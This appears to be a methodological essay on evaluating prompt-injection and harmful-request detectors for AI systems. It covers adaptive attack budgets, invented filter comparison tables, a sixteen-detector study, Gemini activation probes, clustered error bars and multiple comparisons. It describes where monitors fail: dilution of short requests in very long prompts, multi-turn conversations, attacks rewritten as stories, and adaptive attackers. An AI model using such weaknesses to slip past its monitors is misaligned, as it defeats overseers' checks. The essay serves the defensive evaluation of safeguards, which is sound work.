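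### How strong an attacker is worth testing?

Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as the best attack takes. Few real attackers are like that. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) put adaptive attacks last in a roadmap for testing detectors of unfamiliar images, and say they don't consider withstanding them the ultimate goal. That is reasonable where the main danger is an unusual photograph that nobody has tampered with. Very strong attacks can also make a comparison useless. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's four simpler detectors all caught close to nothing in the worst case, so a company would have little basis for choosing among them from that result, even if some work better than others against the attackers it actually faces.

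Limiting an attacker's computing power is a poor way to make the attacker more realistic. *Obfuscated Gradients* argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues likewise see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000.

Limits on attempts are different because the company can enforce them. If it locks an account after five blocked prompts, an attacker who needs 100 attempts needs about 20 accounts. But if the filter's weights are public, the attacker can do the whole search on a private copy and send only the prompt that works. A test that gives the attacker only ten attempts is then far too lenient on the filter, however strictly the company limits its users.

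Since the right budget is uncertain, the evaluator can plot the worst-case detection rate against the number of attempts. A company that can limit attackers to ten attempts can use the detection rate at ten, while one with a public filter can use the rate where the curve levels off. If the curve is still falling at the largest budget tested, the attack hasn't reached its full strength.

The company can also weight static and adaptive attacks by how common they are. Suppose filter A catches 98% of static attacks and 10% of adaptive ones, while filter B catches 85% and 40%. If a share q of attacks are adaptive, A catches 98 − 88q per cent of all attacks and B catches 85 − 45q per cent, so A is better as long as q is below about 30%. If the company compared only the worst cases, it would choose B whatever the value of q.

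That calculation treats the two groups as separate, but weak attackers can copy strong ones. Bayoumi and colleagues released 664 attacks that had succeeded against defended models. Evaluators can use them to test new defences, and anyone else can send them unchanged as static attacks. If attackers share what works, filter A's 98% may soon fall.

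## Combining the tests in one evaluation

A company that has run several kinds of test still has to decide which result to act on. Suppose it has tested three filters for a new email system. The table gives each filter's TPR in each test. For simplicity, every filter has an FPR of 1% in every test. Recalibration here means refitting the last layer with 20 labelled emails. The adaptive attacker targets the frozen version of each filter.

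| Filter | In-distribution | Frozen transfer | After recalibration | Adaptive attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

### Choosing from the table

The best filter depends on whether the company will get labels and whether attackers will respond:

| Labels from the new system | Attackers | Best filter | Its TPR |
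|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive quickly | Don't respond | A | 0.90 |
| Never arrive | Don't respond | B | 0.85 |
| Either | Respond | C | 0.60 |

Labels that arrive late are an intermediate case. If the company recalibrates after a share u of the period has passed, A catches 0.90 − 0.20u of the attacks and B catches 0.87 − 0.02u. A catches more than B only if u is below 1/6, so over a year the company has about two months to label its emails and recalibrate if A is to catch more.

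The same reasoning applies to attackers. If a share q of attacks are adaptive and no labels arrive, B catches 0.85 − 0.50q of attacks and C catches 0.80 − 0.20q, so C is better once q exceeds 1/6. With quick labels, C overtakes A when q is about 21%. The 21% figure assumes that an adaptive attacker does equally well against the recalibrated version of each filter, which none of the four tests measured.

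The average favours C in every situation, although C is last in two of the four tests and second in another. This is because the filters' TPRs differ by 0.30 under adaptive attack and by at most 0.15 in any other test, so the adaptive test largely decides the average. Averaging ranks instead makes B the winner. With two points for first place and one for second, B has 5 points, A has 4 and C has 3. But if the company drops C from the comparison, A and B tie with two wins each, though their test scores haven't changed.

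*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight such ranking procedures, borrowed from voting theory, and lets users enter their own preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes earlier work that applied Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, to benchmarks and found a trade-off between diverse tests and stable rankings. A better voting rule wouldn't help the company much, because each test represents a different possible future and the company has some idea which one it faces.

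A real table also needs two error rates in each cell, one for missed attacks and one for blocked benign prompts. When Shire and Kim put an official-looking instruction at the start of benign prompts, a fine-tuned DeBERTa filter blocked 92% of those prompts. A single score for "robustness to shift" would have combined these false positives with missed attacks.

### Sixteen prompt-injection detectors

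Akinrele and Gowda, in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, ran an evaluation of this kind in May 2026. They trained 16 detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets and chose each threshold on another 149. They then kept the thresholds fixed for four tests:

| Test | Attacks | Benign prompts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | From the training datasets | From the training datasets | 149 |
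| Broad | HarmBench | Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 768 |
| Hard negatives | A set of prompt injections | NotInject, harmless prompts with words like "ignore" | 678 |
| Standard injection | Qualifire | Qualifire | 3,986 |

They trained on three random splits of the source data and kept the three outside test sets the same. The spread between runs therefore reflects the choice of training prompts but not of outside test prompts.

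Their main measure at the frozen threshold was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. They also reported AUROC and the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, read off the ROC curve. Macro-F1 on an outside set measures how well a detector transfers with its threshold frozen, while the TPR at a 1% FPR measures what it could detect if someone reset the threshold using benign prompts from that set.

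The table gives macro-F1, then the TPR at 1% FPR, for five of the detectors. The "rules" are a hand-written score that rises when a prompt contains, for example, text meant to cancel earlier instructions or look like a system message.

| Detector | In-distribution | Broad | Hard negatives | Standard injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.60 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.23 | 0.67 / 0.04 |
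| Text embedding with rules | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.01 | 0.73 / 0.06 |
| RoBERTa | 0.95 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.44 | 0.64 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.10 |
| RoBERTa with rules | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.64 / 0.12 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.10 |

The detector with the best macro-F1 changes from test to test, and in each of the four tests a different detector has the best TPR at 1% FPR. Some of the leads are too small to be reliable. DeBERTa leads the broad test by less than 0.01, but its macro-F1 has a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs. On the hard negatives, the word-count detector leads DeBERTa by 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.05, while its lead of 0.17 over RoBERTa is much more reliable.

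The word-count detector is also the weakest of the five by AUROC in distribution (0.896) and the strongest on the hard negatives (0.923), so the reversal isn't just an effect of thresholds. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the reversal to telltale wording in that set of attacks and don't expect it to generalise. Adding explicit flags for phrases that override instructions raised the detector's AUROC to 0.920 in distribution, so a developer with only that test would have kept them. But the flags lowered its AUROC to 0.778 on the hard negatives, whose benign prompts deliberately contain such wording.

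Thresholds did matter elsewhere. In distribution, the word-count detector was 60% accurate, while flagging every prompt would have been 73% accurate. This isn't very surprising, since there were only 41 benign prompts to set the threshold on.

Benign prompts that score higher than most of the attacks must be causing the low TPRs at strict FPRs. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration and suggest trying temperature scaling, but these TPRs come from the ROC curve, which rescaling doesn't change.

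They also tested ProtectAI's ready-made detector. On the standard injections, it had a higher AUROC than the detectors they compared it with and caught 33% of attacks at a 5% FPR, but on the hard negatives it caught 0.3%. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found the same instability on other data, with the strongest small detector varying across three injection benchmarks.

The study covers two of the four columns in the invented table for the company, plus recalibration that moves only the threshold. It doesn't test an adaptive attacker or refitting with target labels, so it can't show whether DeBERTa would keep its advantage at strict FPRs in either case.

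### Probes for Gemini

Developers can also use several tests to help design a detector. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) wanted a probe that could detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such a probe needs very little extra computation because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas asking a second language model about every prompt could double the computation.

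They trained most of the probes on short prompts and a few multi-turn conversations, including 41 attacks. They set thresholds on separate validation data that deliberately differed from the test data. The ordinary benign prompts excluded coding in validation and were only about coding in the test. The long prompts combined a request with whole code repositories, and the benign ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

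The table gives error rates in per cent for some of the 16 detectors. All except the last are probes.

| Detector | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
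| Attention probe, maximum over tokens | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Attention-weighted mean, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The attention-weighted mean misses 88% of attacks on long prompts, even though it looks like a good choice on short ones. Averaging can hide a short harmful request in a long prompt. If the request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt each score −1, the unweighted mean is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. Attention gives suspicious tokens more weight, but evidently not enough to overcome this dilution.

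Taking the maximum over tokens solves this but causes more false alarms on long benign prompts, because every additional token is another chance of a high score. This probe caught all the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore averaged the scores within every window of ten tokens and used the highest average. This keeps one odd token from triggering an alarm by itself, and keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of a short request. Training on long prompts worked about as well, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

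The multi-turn test led to no such repair. The window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks. The maximum-based probe missed only 3%, but it flagged 70% of harmless conversations about security. Kramár and colleagues say their work doesn't fully solve the problem of this shift.

In the red-teaming test, another model rewrote each attack as a story. The window probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. An automated search for better attack instructions raised the attacker's success rate from 20% to 26%. The final test rewrote each attack only once, because an attacker given feedback over ten turns had done no better than one making ten independent attempts. An attacker who kept trying would presumably get more attacks through, and the measured detection rates are only upper bounds on the worst-case detection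 rate. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Since neither the probe nor the language model was best everywhere, they combined the two. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone. However, the error bars are wide, and they chose the best operating point using the test data. Google has since used the findings in the probes that monitor Gemini for its users.

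The choice among probes was less clear than the choice of method. Three of the new probes were statistically indistinguishable, and the one Kramár and colleagues selected didn't have the lowest error. They chose it over a similar probe because its results varied less.

### Giving every detector the same chances

In a fair comparison across several tests, every detector gets the same labels, as in a recalibration test, and the same amount of tuning, and the attacker gets the same number of attempts against each detector.

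*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) used the same number of images in each test of its image detectors: 800 clean and 100 altered images to build the detector, 100 clean images to set the threshold, and 100 of each kind for testing. A simple baseline, which compares a model's hidden states with the averages for clean and altered images, was almost perfect on familiar images. On new kinds of images its precision fell to about 70%, and on one dataset it caught almost none of the images altered by a new attack. Because the number of images was the same throughout, a shortage of examples can't explain the difference.

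Tuning also affects how detectors compare. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical seed, while choosing a better type of probe lowered it by up to 3.9 points. A new detector trained from 100 seeds can therefore appear to beat an equally good older one trained from a single seed, but the extra seeds can't close the gap between a bad design and a good one.

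Evaluators should also state exactly what a test withholds from training. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, trained one detector on a mixture of attacks and tested it on each attack separately. They note that this doesn't test unseen attacks, so they also trained on attacks that need full access to the model and tested on attacks that don't.

### Intervals for related examples

Test prompts often come in groups, such as variants of one attack, and a detector that misses one of them will probably miss the others. The usual standard error treats them as independent and comes out too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction:

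SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here s_ic is the result on example i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall mean and n is the number of examples. The added term is large when results within a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean.

For clusters of equal size m, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two results from the same cluster. Suppose the company tests B and C on 1,000 attacks made from 50 malicious instructions, each pasted into 20 emails. B catches 100 attacks that C misses, and C catches 50 that B misses, which gives B its lead of 5 percentage points in frozen transfer. If the attacks were independent, the 95% interval for this lead would run from 2.6 to 7.4 points. If the differences between B's and C's results have a correlation of 0.3 across attacks that share an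 instruction, the design effect is 6.7. The interval then runs from −1.2 to 11.2 points, which includes zero, so the company can no longer be confident that B is better.

The comparison uses the difference between B and C on each attack, so attacks that are hard for both filters cancel out. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied this approach to neighbouring models on a leaderboard, with the questions clustered by subject. The benchmark was too small to settle 4 of 9 comparisons without clustering, and 6 with it. One comparison that seemed to need 432 questions without clustering needed 13,621 with it, more than the benchmark contains.

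The emails in the example are a second source of dependence, because attacks with different instructions share them. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) addressed a similar problem with pairs of jokes, where two pairs could share either joke, by using an estimator that allows for both kinds of overlap.

Another common method is the bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times and recalculates the result each time. *evalci* (2026), a software library, resamples whole clusters, as King and colleagues did with groups of related agent sessions. Resampling clusters works well only when there are many of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all settings with fewer than 100 examples, and advises against using them on samples that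 small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard intervals are also too narrow on small test sets, and got better results from a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. Seven attack families are too few to show reliably how performance varies across families in general, whatever the method.

A large evaluation can include small test sets. The Gemini probes' false-alarm rates on multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1.64%, which suggests that this test had only 61 conversations. The window probe's rate of 11.5% would then correspond to 7 false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 6% to 22%.

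### Many comparisons and one main test

Comparing three filters in pairs on four tests gives 12 comparisons. If all the filters were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level would be 46%. Akinrele and Gowda's 16 detectors, four tests and seven measures allow 3,360 comparisons, of which about 168 would look significant by chance if the detectors were equally good.

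Holm's method corrects for running 12 tests at once. The evaluator sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The chance of even one false claim is then at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false claims among all claims. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison it runs, including any the user may not want to report.

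The correction makes real differences harder to establish, which is one reason to choose a main test in advance. Suppose the smallest p-value is 0.01, for B against A in frozen transfer. With 12 comparisons, it would have to be below 0.004, so B's lead would not count as significant. If the company had declared frozen transfer its main test, there would be only three comparisons, the limit would be 0.017, and B's lead would count. *Presentation Sensitivity* divides its tests this way, into a primary group of 369 and a secondary group of 1,656.

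Preregistration makes the choice binding, at least in principle. Researchers publish their hypotheses, design and planned analysis before the experiment, and later report any departures from that plan (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). For detectors that still need tuning, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning method instead of the final settings.

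The company might write down that it expects no labels for six months and will choose the filter with the highest TPR in frozen transfer at an FPR of at most 1%, rejecting any filter that catches less than 30% of adaptive attacks. The minimum lets the other tests rule out a filter but not decide between acceptable ones. With the figures in the invented table, this rule selects B.

### Are several tests worth it?

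Running every test on every filter is expensive, because the adaptive test needs a new attack for each detector and recalibration needs labels. A safer way to save money than dropping filters early is to skip tests that couldn't change the decision. A company that will never have labels, for example, doesn't need the recalibration column, though few companies can confidently rule out the expensive adaptive test. Running the cheap tests first and dropping the weakest filters also saves money, but if the company kept only the two best filters from the in-distribution test, it would lose C, the only one that catches more than half of the adaptive attacks.

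More tests also give a developer more results to choose from. If four tests each have a standard error of 3 points, a detector that is no better than its rival will on average appear about 3 points better in its most favourable test. Publishing every result and naming the main test in advance should prevent most of this selective reporting. But *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) asked researchers about such a procedure, and one noted that people could depart from their plan without anyone noticing. Another said the best measure can be hard to identify beforehand.

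The Gemini evaluation shows that the second worry is realistic. Its overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic by 50, false alarms on harmless security questions by 2 and missed attacks by 5. Kramár and colleagues raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 after seeing that the resulting detectors missed far too many of them. The prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error of any single detector with the new weights but comes eighth with the old ones, which put the attention-weighted mean third even though it misses 92% of the long attacks. The change was sensible, but they could not have made it under a strict plan. They disclosed it and published both sets of results, so readers can at least check which conclusions depend on the weights.

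The image-detector study tried reading a different layer of the model when its own method did badly on new attacks, and this worked much better. But a user facing an unknown attack wouldn't know which layer to pick.

Reusing the target data is a subtler problem, because each time a developer changes the detector after seeing results on that data, it becomes a little more like training data. In practice, this has often done less harm than one might fear. Researchers built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks and found accuracy drops of 3% to 15%, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes these mostly to distribution shift. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones.

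That experience comes mainly from benchmarks with one score, and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it extends to benchmarks with several. One explanation for the good experience with single scores is that developers react only to clear new records, which are rare and reveal little about the test data. With several criteria, a detector can set a record under many weightings of them, so developers have many more records to react to. Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of criteria d, the test set size needed in the worst case grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once d reaches a constant multiple of log k, the size needed grows like √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

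They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. Their attacker submitted thousands of random combinations of two models, then used the feedback to build a final submission. When the benchmark revealed only new records in the average score, 49% of the time the final submission came first on the reused data but not on fresh data. This happened 95% of the time when the benchmark revealed the full results of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria.

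Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. Their attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a person would make by hand, but automated search easily reaches the lower end. Kramár and colleagues let a program invent about 2,500 probe designs and score them, partly on long-context data that they otherwise reserved for testing. They don't think this distorted their results much, because one of the resulting probes also did well on a different model and different data.

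The best protection is a target dataset that nobody uses until the final comparison. But it works only once, and new email systems with labelled attacks are scarce. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes reusing a test set by telling the developer only whether a change passed and dividing a fixed error budget among all the possible sequences of answers. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible sequences. Dividing a 5% budget equally leaves about 0.005% for each, so small improvements will usually fail unless the test set is very large. The method would also be of little help in diagnosing a detector's failures, since a "no" could result from either missed long attacks or false alarms.

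Finally, a test may not match any real use. Benign prompts full of trigger words are rare in most traffic, as are prompts of 900,000 tokens, and the audit of eleven agent-detector evaluations found attack shares that few companies will see. Such tests can still help find faults. The very long prompts clearly showed that averaging dilutes a short request, and the same fault would do some damage at more ordinary lengths. But an evaluator shouldn't average these results with all the others, because then the more dramatic a result is, the more it affects the choice of filter.

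The reverse problem is harder to fix. In real use, the emails will keep changing while the company recalibrates its filter and attackers respond to the recalibrated version. Testing each filter on old and new data, both frozen and recalibrated, against static and adaptive attacks would take eight tests per filter, but the invented table has four. One of the missing tests is an adaptive attack on the recalibrated filters. If recalibration made A easier to evade, A could be the wrong choice even if labels arrive quickly and relatively few attackers adapt.
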